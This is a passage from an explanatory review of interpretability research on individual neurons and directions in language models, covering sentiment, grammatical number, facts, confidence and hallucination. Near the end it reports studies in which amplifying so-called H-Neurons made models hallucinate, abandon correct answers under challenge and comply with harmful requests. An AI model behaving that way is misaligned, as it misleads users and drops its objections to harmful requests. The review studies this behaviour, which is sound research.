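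Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the models use the direction. In pairs of prompts with opposite sentiment, they replaced one prompt's value along the direction with the other's and left the rest of the vector unchanged. With a direction they had trained for this purpose, the swap reversed a Pythia model's answer in every template review and in 53.5% of phrase pairs from SST. With the simple difference of averages, it reversed 81.8% and 17.4%, respectively. They acknowledge that training a direction to have the largest possible effect risks overfitting, but they had not trained this one on the SST phrases.

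They also removed the representation while the model was running, which neither team had done with the sentiment neuron. They began with SST reviews that a larger Pythia model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. The model clearly depends on the sentiment direction for this task, but it may also use other information, since accuracy stayed above chance.

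Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points. A comma expresses no opinion, so the model must be collecting the sentiment of earlier words at commas. The sentiment neuron may do something similar when its value changes greatly at the end of a sentence, after words that express no opinion.

Newer models also have a shared sentiment direction, but it accounts for only part of the difference between positive and negative text. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write positive and negative versions of 221 events in eight styles, such as formal or child-friendly. They then subtracted the activations of each negative text from those of its positive partner in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. On average, the differences pointed almost exactly along the shared direction, with a median cosine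 similarity of at least 0.953, where 1 means the same direction. But for individual pairs, removing that direction left 83% to 91% of the length of the difference.

The remainder is smaller than its length suggests, because it is the squared lengths that add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem. If the shared direction accounts for 19% of the squared length, removing it still leaves $\sqrt{0.81}$, or 90%, of the length. Some of the remainder probably reflects the different words in the two texts. Some of it varied consistently with style, and when Du and colleagues added components of this kind to Llama's activations, the output changed in tone but kept the requested sentiment in 98.7% of cases. The remainder is therefore good evidence that tone affects how these models represent sentiment, but weak evidence that they store positivity a second time.

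## Units that carry grammatical number, and rankings of neurons by probes

Grammatical agreement allows a sharper test of single units than sentiment does, because every sentence has one right answer. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to match "boy", although "cars" is closer. A network that reads one word at a time must therefore carry the subject's number past the second noun. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the cells that do this. They also disabled cells while the network was reading, a test missing from the work on quotation marks and sentiment.

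Lakretz and colleagues used an LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained in 2018 to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. It had two layers of 650 cells and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. They wrote seven types of test sentence, with 600 examples for each combination of singular and plural nouns. In the simplest type, the verb directly follows the subject, as in "the boy greets". Other types put adverbs, a name ("near Pat") or a second noun ("near the car") between the subject and the verb. The network gets a sentence right if it gives the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

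### Removing one unit at a time

The team set each of the 1,300 cells to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Only two cells, 776 and 988, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hard sentences when set to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Start of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
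|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 seriously reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when the subject was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. A claim about a unit's role requires this kind of specific damage. On a set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. A study that tested only natural sentences could therefore easily have missed the singular unit.

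Removing units one by one can also miss units that influence the verb but are not essential. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) describes an automatic search for a few units whose values can be reset to change the verb's number. In all 25 runs, the search selected unit 776 and two units that the 2019 study had not reported, 79 and 498. It selected unit 988 in 44% of runs. The network depends most on the two original units, 776 and 988, but other units can also affect the verb's number.

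### How the gates store and release the number

An LSTM cell keeps its old value while its forget gate is at 1, and adds a new candidate value when its input gate is at 1. Here is how the singular unit would ideally behave as the network reads "the boy near the cars", with gate values rounded to 0 or 1.

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
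| boy | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0 | any | −1 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | any | −1 | 0 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | any | −1 | 1 |

At "boy" the cell clears its old value and stores −1. The input gate then closes, so "cars" cannot overwrite the value. The verb comes after "cars", and at that point the output gate opens and releases tanh(−1), or about −0.76. The cell is in the last layer, so this number feeds directly into the logits. If the cell's output weight is −2 for "greets" and +2 for "greet", it raises the logit for "greets" by 1.52 and lowers the logit for "greet" by the same amount, which multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 21.

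If the subject is "boys", the singular unit's input gate stays shut and its value stays near 0, while the plural unit stores a negative value. This also makes the ablation more convincing, because 0 is a value the singular unit normally takes. The damage is therefore unlikely to come from giving later weights an input outside their normal range.

The average gate values over the test sentences followed this scheme closely, except that the input gate did not close completely on the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "school buses", where the second noun determines the number of the subject.

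The gates need some signal that the verb has not yet arrived. To find its source, the team labelled words in 1,303 sentences with the number of grammatical phrases still open at that point, and fitted a linear regression to predict this number from all the cells. The regression explained 85% of the variation in test sentences. One of the cells with the largest weights, unit 1150, rises between a subject and its verb and drops abruptly afterwards, even when another verb comes in between. Its connections to the two number units are exceptionally strong compared with those units' other inputs. While unit 1150 is positive, these connections push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which helps the number units keep their stored value. When it turns negative after the verb, the connections push the gates the other way, and the number units can store the number of a new subject.

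The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than that for the number units. Lakretz and colleagues ablated it only together with the other units that predicted phrase depth. Removing the group reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun, although one comparison fell just short of statistical significance. The search that removed each unit individually did not single out 1150, so other units probably help time the gates.

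### Short distances

Neither number unit mattered when the verb came right after the subject, so the network must have another source for the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict that number from all the cells except 776 and 988 at the subject, then applied it to the same cells at later words. They used only sentences whose two nouns differed in number. The classifier worked for several words, up to the "the" before the second noun. At the second noun its accuracy fell far below chance, to almost always wrong, because the other cells now held the number of "cars" instead.

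The team found ten units in the second layer that switch in this way. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of the same size. These units also explain why, in the ablation table, the network still completes "the boy near the car" correctly without the singular unit, since the last noun is singular too. The long-range units nearly always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb, so some of its errors may come from short-range units outweighing them.

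### The same units in Italian

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested whether the result was an accident of one network. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, they repeated the search on 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. When a singular noun stood between a plural subject and its verb, removing two units lowered average accuracy to chance. Removing more lowered it to about 10%, because the networks then predicted a singular verb almost every time. The most important unit showed the same gate behaviour in 19 of the 20 networks. In seven of these, a single unit stored both singular and plural, with opposite signs. Grammatical gender was similarly concentrated, since removing three units brought accuracy close to chance.

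If so few units carry number over a distance, the network should have trouble carrying two numbers at once. In "The boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters", the network has to keep the plural of "boys" for "know" while keeping the singular of "farmer" past "fathers" for "watches". As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb but better than chance on the outer one. It made almost no errors when two similar dependencies came one after the other, so the difficulty lay in holding both at once. Sixty-one Italian students also made more mistakes on the inner verb, but they stayed above chance.

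This is better evidence than another ablation would have been, because the description of a few units correctly predicted a failure on a type of sentence that was not used to find them.

A transformer has less need for such a cell, because its attention layers can look back at the subject when predicting the verb. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, found that pretrained models use two mechanisms for agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence, and use similar sets of neurons for similar structures. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) adds that in models trained to predict the next word, these neurons overlap across languages, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports overlap between types of agreement.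 All these findings, like the later work on agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, concern groups of neurons.

### Ranking every neuron by a property

Testing each unit on purpose-built sentences takes a lot of work for one property. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, proposed a faster method that works for any property with labelled examples. They ran text through LSTM translation models and language models, recorded the activations $z_i$ at each word, and trained a linear probe to predict the word's label $l_i$, such as "verb" or "adjective". The probe's weights $\theta$ minimise

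$$-\sum_i \log P(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \sum |\theta| + \lambda_2 \sum \theta^2$$

The first term measures the prediction errors. The second is the L1 penalty that singled out the sentiment neuron, and the third penalises squared weights. The squared penalty reduces the problem of hidden redundancy. If two neurons are exact copies and the probe needs a total weight of 2, the L1 penalty is 2 however the probe divides the weight between them. But the sum of squares is 4 if one neuron gets all the weight and only 2 if each gets half, so the probe gives weight to both.

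Dalvi and colleagues then rank the neurons by the size of their weights. For each label, they take the neurons with the largest weights until these account for a small percentage of the label's total weight. They raise the percentage step by step and add new neurons to the list as they appear. To check the ranking, they keep some of the neurons and set the rest to zero. For parts of speech in an English language model, the probe was 92.9% accurate with all neurons, 54.2% with the top tenth and 18.4% with the bottom tenth.

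However, a probe trained from scratch on the lowest-ranked tenth of neurons was 62.4% accurate, compared with 85.8% for the highest-ranked tenth. With a fifth of the neurons, the accuracies were 79.2% and 89.4%. Much of the information is therefore available even in the lowest-ranked neurons.

In the translation models, some properties needed far fewer neurons than others. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that accounted for a quarter of a label's total weight. Months of the year needed only a couple, while nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen. The ten words that most strongly activated one "month" neuron were nine names of months and "presidential". *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied a similar probe to transformers and again found that the number varied by property, with fewer neurons for interjections than for verbs.

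Labeling each English word with its most frequent part of speech, without any neural network, is already 91.6% accurate. The probe on the language model was only 1.3 points better. It may mostly have learned to identify individual words, so some of the highest-ranked "verb" neurons could be responding to particular common verbs.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

A second method ranks neurons without labels. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, reasoned that if a neuron matters, separately trained networks should have one like it. They trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents, three for each of five target languages and three that only copied English. They then ranked each neuron in the top layer of the encoder, which reads the English sentence, by the strongest correlation between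 its activations and those of a neuron in any other model.

Setting the top 50 of a model's 500 ranked neurons to zero lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, by 15 to 20 points. Setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by 2 or 3 points. Many of the top neurons tracked simple properties, such as a word's position in its sentence. In 13 of the 15 translation models, one neuron detected text in parentheses, quotes or brackets clearly better than any other, similar to the cells that Karpathy and colleagues had seen.

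Dalvi and colleagues used the same method and compared it with their probes. Removing the neurons that best predicted parts of speech harmed translation less than removing the neurons with close counterparts in other models. So a neuron can help predict a grammatical label without being one of the most important for translation.

Bau and colleagues also tried to control the translation. They used labels to find neurons in the English encoder that predicted a property of the Spanish output, such as its tense, rather than simply taking the top neurons from the cross-model ranking. They then set these neurons to a new value at the relevant word and counted a success if the corresponding Spanish word had the desired property.

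| Change | Neurons altered | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Grammatical number | 5 | 37% |
| Grammatical gender | 5 | 21% |

Changing a single neuron switched most past-tense verbs to the present and lowered the translation's score by about 2 BLEU points. When a verb did not change to the intended tense, it seldom kept its original one. In attempts to turn present into past, 42% of the words had no tensed counterpart in the translation, and only 8% stayed in the present. Altering more than five neurons did not help with number and gender, which Bau and colleagues think were harder to control because more neurons carry them.

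To change one example sentence from past to present, the team set the neuron to −20 in the French model and −50 in the Chinese one, far outside the range of −1 to 1 in which an LSTM's hidden values always lie. These results show that the neuron can push the translation towards a tense, but they are poor evidence of what it does in normal use. The Spanish version is more persuasive, because setting the neuron to 0 was enough to produce the present tense.

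### When a good probe gives a bad ranking

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that a probe's high accuracy on its top-ranked neurons can be misleading evidence for its ranking, because the accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the neurons. They separated the two effects by giving each probe rankings from other methods. They also gave it a random ranking and each ranking in reverse, with the supposedly least useful neurons first.

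They tested multilingual BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, on 13 grammatical properties in nine languages. Their neurons were the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not the hidden neurons of an MLP, and the architecture gives little reason to expect such coordinates to have individual meanings. One probe was the linear one from Dalvi and colleagues. The other, from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020), models each neuron's activations for each label as a bell curve and ranks neurons by repeatedly adding the one that most improves the probe.

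In slightly under half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, every ranking did better than a random one and the random one did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other probe did with its own best neurons. Judging a ranking by the accuracy of its own probe could therefore lead someone to choose the worse ranking.

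The bell-curve probe was usually more accurate, but Antverg and Belinkov used Hewitt and Liang's randomised labels to show that this was partly because it memorised words. Both rankings were informative, since their top neurons nearly always gave higher accuracy than their bottom ones. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the other method's ranking than with its own.

Their second objection is that a model may contain information without using it. To test this, they changed the top-ranked neurons inside BERT and looked at the words it then produced. A successful change of tense would turn "makes" into "made" but not into "prepared". Setting neurons to zero was almost useless for this. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output, and the errors that did appear were mostly common words or stray punctuation.

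Shifting the neurons worked much better. For each neuron, Antverg and Belinkov took the difference between its average values for, say, feminine and masculine words, and shifted its activation by a multiple of that difference. In layer 2, shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender changed 49% of the output words, and in 37% of cases the result was the same word with the wrong gender. Setting 50 neurons from the same ranking to zero caused errors in only 1% of words, and never produced the same word with the wrong gender. From ablation alone, they would have concluded that these neurons had little to do with gender.

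The most effective ranking used no probe and ordered neurons by the size of the difference between their averages. For Spanish number in the last layer, it changed only the word's number in 40% of cases with 80 neurons. The linear ranking did so in 23% of cases with 150 neurons, and the bell-curve ranking in 16% with 140, although the bell-curve probe had been more accurate than the linear one. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the simple ranking favours neurons that the model uses.

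The results support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. The simple ranking puts the neurons with the largest differences between their averages first, and the shift moves each neuron in proportion to that difference. The ranking therefore selects the neurons that the shift will move furthest, which gives it an advantage whether or not the model relies on them more. The comparison between the two probe rankings is less affected by this bias, and there the more accurate probe still had the less effective ranking.

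### Do networks that generalise depend less on single units?

A more basic doubt is whether good networks rely much on single units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied this by training some image classifiers on correct labels and others on partly or fully shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. They then set more and more units to zero in random order, and the networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner.

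The same held for networks trained without shuffled labels. Among 200 with the same design and training images, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. A network that has learned a general rule presumably needs less of its capacity than one that stores many separate cases, so a random deletion is less likely to remove something it needs.

Morcos and colleagues also measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image:

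$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its average for the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. If a network relied most on its selective units, removing them should do the most harm. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095. In networks trained on small colour photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, though nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers.

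This is a good reason not to infer a unit's importance from how clear its meaning looks. It does not conflict with the agreement results, because Morcos and colleagues averaged the harm over all images, whereas the number units matter mainly when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. Random deletion would also tend to miss the number units, since removing a random tenth of the LSTM's 1,300 cells would leave both in place about 81% of the time. Morcos and colleagues caution that they tested selectivity for whole classes of image, and that units selective for narrower features might behave differently.

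## Feed-forward neurons in transformers: text patterns, facts and confidence

Unlike an LSTM cell, a neuron in a transformer's MLP carries nothing from one token to the next. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that such a neuron works like an entry in a lookup table, pairing a pattern in the text so far with the words that usually follow it. They call the input weights of neuron $u$ its key, $k_u$, and its output weights its value, $v_u$. In this notation, the sum from the first section becomes

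$$y = \sum_u \text{ReLU}(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

In their illustration, one key matches text describing a period of time and ending in "a", and its value favours "while" as the next word. The formula applies to any MLP of this type, whatever its neurons do. The substantive claim is that people can recognise the patterns the keys match, and that the values favour words likely to come next.

### Trigger patterns and predicted words

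Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten neurons from each layer at random, which avoids favoring neurons that already look meaningful. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

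The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted one of these patterns. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 up, more of them concerned meaning, such as text about television shows. Removing the last word of a passage also changed the activations less in the upper layers, which would fit with those neurons depending less on the exact wording.

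Three matches out of 25 is a lenient threshold, and only one student looked at each neuron. Students might also have found some patterns in random sets of 25 sentences, although Geva and colleagues argue that three matches would be unlikely there. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also suggests that many neurons have no single meaning, even among their strongest activations.

The evidence for the values is weaker. The team multiplied each value by the model's output embeddings to find the word it favoured most, then checked whether that word was the one that followed the neuron's top sentence beginning. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the share of matches rose, reaching 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected from guessing but still a small share of neurons. The test is strict, since a value could favour many suitable words without ranking that particular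 one first. It also assumes that early layers represent words in the same way as the output does, and they may have had so few matches because they don't.

Some neurons fit the account very well. One in layer 15 gave its highest score to "part", and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly, many of which presumably ended in phrases like "in large". However, the model's prediction seldom comes from one such neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's highest-scoring word was not the highest-scoring word of any single neuron.

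### Neurons for facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) asked whether a few feed-forward neurons store a particular fact. They used BERT, a model that fills in missing words and has 12 layers with 3,072 of these neurons each. They treated BERT as knowing that Dublin is the capital of Ireland if it could complete "The capital of Ireland is ___" correctly.

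To find the neurons responsible, Dai and colleagues gave each one a score. Let $\bar{w}$ be the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is set to $w$. The score is

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

This means raising the activation from 0 to its normal value and adding up the resulting changes in the probability of "Dublin". They approximated the integral with 20 steps. If the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the score is 0.2.

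For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. Some of these might respond to the prompt's grammar or vocabulary, so they repeated this with differently worded prompts for the same fact, about nine on average. They then kept only the neurons that appeared for at least 70% of the prompts, and adjusted this threshold until each relation, such as "capital of", had an average of two to five neurons per fact. The final average was 4.13. The number is small because they tuned the method to make it small, so it is not evidence that BERT stores facts in so few neurons.

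Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, for example from 0.50 to about 0.35. Doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen by the size of their activation had almost no effect.

The suppression result is not very surprising, because the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. As the formula is written, with the other neurons unchanged, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. The increase from doubling is better evidence, because the selection did not use activations above the normal value.

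Dai and colleagues also collected new sentences from the web. The selected neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer masked, compared with 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first part. But the neurons for the Irish capital responded much more strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" than to a sentence calling Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations. Some of the neurons therefore probably respond to the relation, or to the usual wording for it, and would be active for Paris and France too.

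### Applying the same method to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar rather than facts, looking for the neurons that make BERT choose "those" over "that" before "horses". The search returned one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plurals "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared for every pairing of a plural determiner with a noun.

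Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words that the search had not used, such as "both" and "several", less likely. This suggests that the neuron is related to grammatical number. But "scattered" also became less likely, even though it does not need a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, rather than a rule of grammar.

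Suppressing the neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's answers. This small effect is consistent with a 29% fall in the probability of "Dublin", because a fall of that size often leaves it the most likely answer. Niu and colleagues also cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023), who used the knowledge-neuron method to replace facts in two other models and succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases.

These low rates are a serious problem for the idea that a few neurons hold a fact. They are a weaker objection to the number neurons, because at most one adjective separates the determiner from the noun in this test. Removing the number units from the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied did no serious harm over such short distances either.

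Niu and colleagues also examined ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues (2022) that edits the weights of an MLP. ROME reliably changed the answer to the edited prompt. But after an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. The toothache example is more convincing, because the Rome result could also occur if the model stored the two directions of a fact separately. Niu and colleagues infer that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and that the model's knowledge also depends on attention and the order of its layers.

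*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for knowledge neurons to models that process images and text. It tests whether suppressing the chosen neurons removes the target knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact. Suppressing neurons chosen by an older method did the least harm to other knowledge, but it also removed less of the target knowledge. Leaving other knowledge intact is therefore not enough to show that a set of neurons holds the target knowledge.

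### Dead neurons, token detectors and positions

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) surveyed all the neurons in the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. Many neurons were "dead", meaning they stayed at zero across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead, though some of these may respond to patterns too rare to appear in that text. Nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network.

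The same early layers contain neurons that detect single tokens. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron only if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. This is much stricter than judging a neuron by the passages that activate it most. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, a small share given that each of its layers has more than 35,000. Most detected several forms of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

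Over 80% of these detectors had output vectors that pointed away from the tokens they detect. For example, the detector for "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". This makes sense because the residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing the next one. It is a clear case of what Gerstner and Schütze call depletion. Geva and colleagues had looked only at the words a value promotes most, which would not show this effect.

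Other neurons depended on where a token was, almost regardless of what it was. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between a neuron being active and the position in the text:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the neuron is active at position $p$, $f$ is how often it is active overall, and $T$ is 2,048. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69. The threshold of 0.05 is so much lower that a neuron active 66% of the time in the first half and 34% in the second would pass it, so passing does not by itself show that a neuron reliably indicates position.

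Some were reliable, however. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off at regular intervals, slightly offset from one another so that together they covered every position. Voita and colleagues argue that such neurons don't fit the key-value account, because they match no pattern in the text and their output vectors don't seem to favour any sensible set of words. This is a fair objection to the account as a description of all MLP neurons, but the token detectors still fit it well.

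The pattern also depends on details of the architecture. The OPT model with 350 million parameters had no dead neurons, and its early neurons did not specialise in a few tokens. Unlike the other models, it applies layer normalisation after each block instead of before. How many neurons a person can interpret may therefore depend on design choices that have little effect on how well the model predicts text.

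### Neurons that recur across training runs

There would be little point in studying a neuron closely if its meaning were an accident of one training run. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, the researchers looked for the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. Bau and colleagues had ranked neurons in translation models in a similar way.

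With so many candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also found the best match among random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and subtracted its correlation from that of the best-matching neuron. If the neurons were like any other set of axes, the mixtures would match just as well. The researchers called a neuron universal if its average advantage over the mixtures was more than 0.5, though they note that there is no principled threshold.

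In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. A small Pythia model had a similar share, while the small GPT-2 had 4.16%. The models being compared shared their architecture and training data, so models that differ more would probably have even fewer matches. The neurons that didn't pass may still be meaningful, because two models could represent the same properties but divide them differently among their neurons.

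The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, another in medical text, and others on a particular letter. They tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as you would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons in late layers that raise or lower the probability of a group of tokens. One makes all numbers between 1700 and 2050 less likely, which would suppress years.

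*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows five models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and more than 80% of them were still universal at the next stage examined. Ablating them significantly raised the prediction error. Part of this increase may be due to their unusually large weights, reported by Gurnee and colleagues, since removing a neuron with large weights generally changes the residual stream more.

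### Neurons that regulate confidence

A few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 have large output weights but barely favour any token over another. This is odd because training penalises large weights, so a neuron should keep them only if they are useful. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons because changing their activations strongly affects the entropy of the model's prediction, or how evenly the model spreads probability over the vocabulary. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons affect entropy.

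The final layer normalisation subtracts the average from the residual stream and divides the result by its standard deviation, so any neuron that makes the stream larger shrinks everything else in it. A simplified example has a stream with two coordinates and a normalisation that only divides by length. The unembedding ignores the second coordinate and multiplies the first by 3 to get the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

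| Stream | Length | First coordinate after normalisation | Logit difference | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 86% |

An entropy neuron that adds 4 to the second coordinate lowers the model's confidence in "Yes" from 95% to 86%, even though the unembedding doesn't use that coordinate. With a full vocabulary, all differences between logits shrink by the same factor, so the tokens stay in the same order.

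Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen of the 768 directions in the small GPT-2's residual stream have almost no effect on the unembedding's output, and that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. They then mean-ablated each neuron and measured the change in prediction error twice, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The team also found entropy neurons in larger models, including LLaMA2 7B.

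These neurons would look irrelevant if judged by their direct contribution to a logit, described in the first section, and a list of top passages would not reveal their role either. On text that repeats itself, they raised the entropy of the prediction, which limits the loss when the repetition does not continue as expected. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When a model is very unsure, its predictions drift towards the overall frequencies of words, and token frequency neurons push the predictions towards or away from those frequencies.

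### Neurons associated with hallucination

Recent studies tie broader behaviours to sets of neurons that differ greatly in size. Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that intervening on about 5% of neurons, which is many thousands in a large model, restored 90% of a model's safety behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claims that a similarly small set predicts hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers.

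Gao and colleagues asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. They used GPT-4o to mark the words that gave the answer. For every neuron, they divided the length of the vector it added to the residual stream by the length of the MLP's whole output, then averaged this ratio separately over the answer words and the remaining words. They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to distinguish the answer words of false responses from everything else. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons". In Gemma-3-4B, about 35 neurons qualified, or 1 in 10,000.

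The table shows how often classifiers built on these neurons recognised hallucinations. The results in brackets are for classifiers built on an equal number of random neurons. The last column gives results for questions about things that don't exist.

| Model | Trivia (%) | Biomedical questions (%) | Invented things (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
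| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The classifiers were trained only on trivia but transferred well to biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B did worse than guessing. All these models have gated neurons, and because the measure ignores the sign of an activation, the same score can stand for two opposite effects in them.

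The team tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent "over-compliance", of which hallucination is one result. The effect did not always increase steadily with the factor. Gemma-3-4B, for example, gave in to challenges more often at first and then less often. The team also compared the neurons with random ones only for detection, not for scaling, so the results do not clearly distinguish over-compliance from a general disturbance that weakens a model's ability to object.

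Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and did include random neurons in the intervention. Detection worked again, very well on biomedical questions and only slightly better than chance on open-ended web questions. The interventions gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-Neurons set to zero | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
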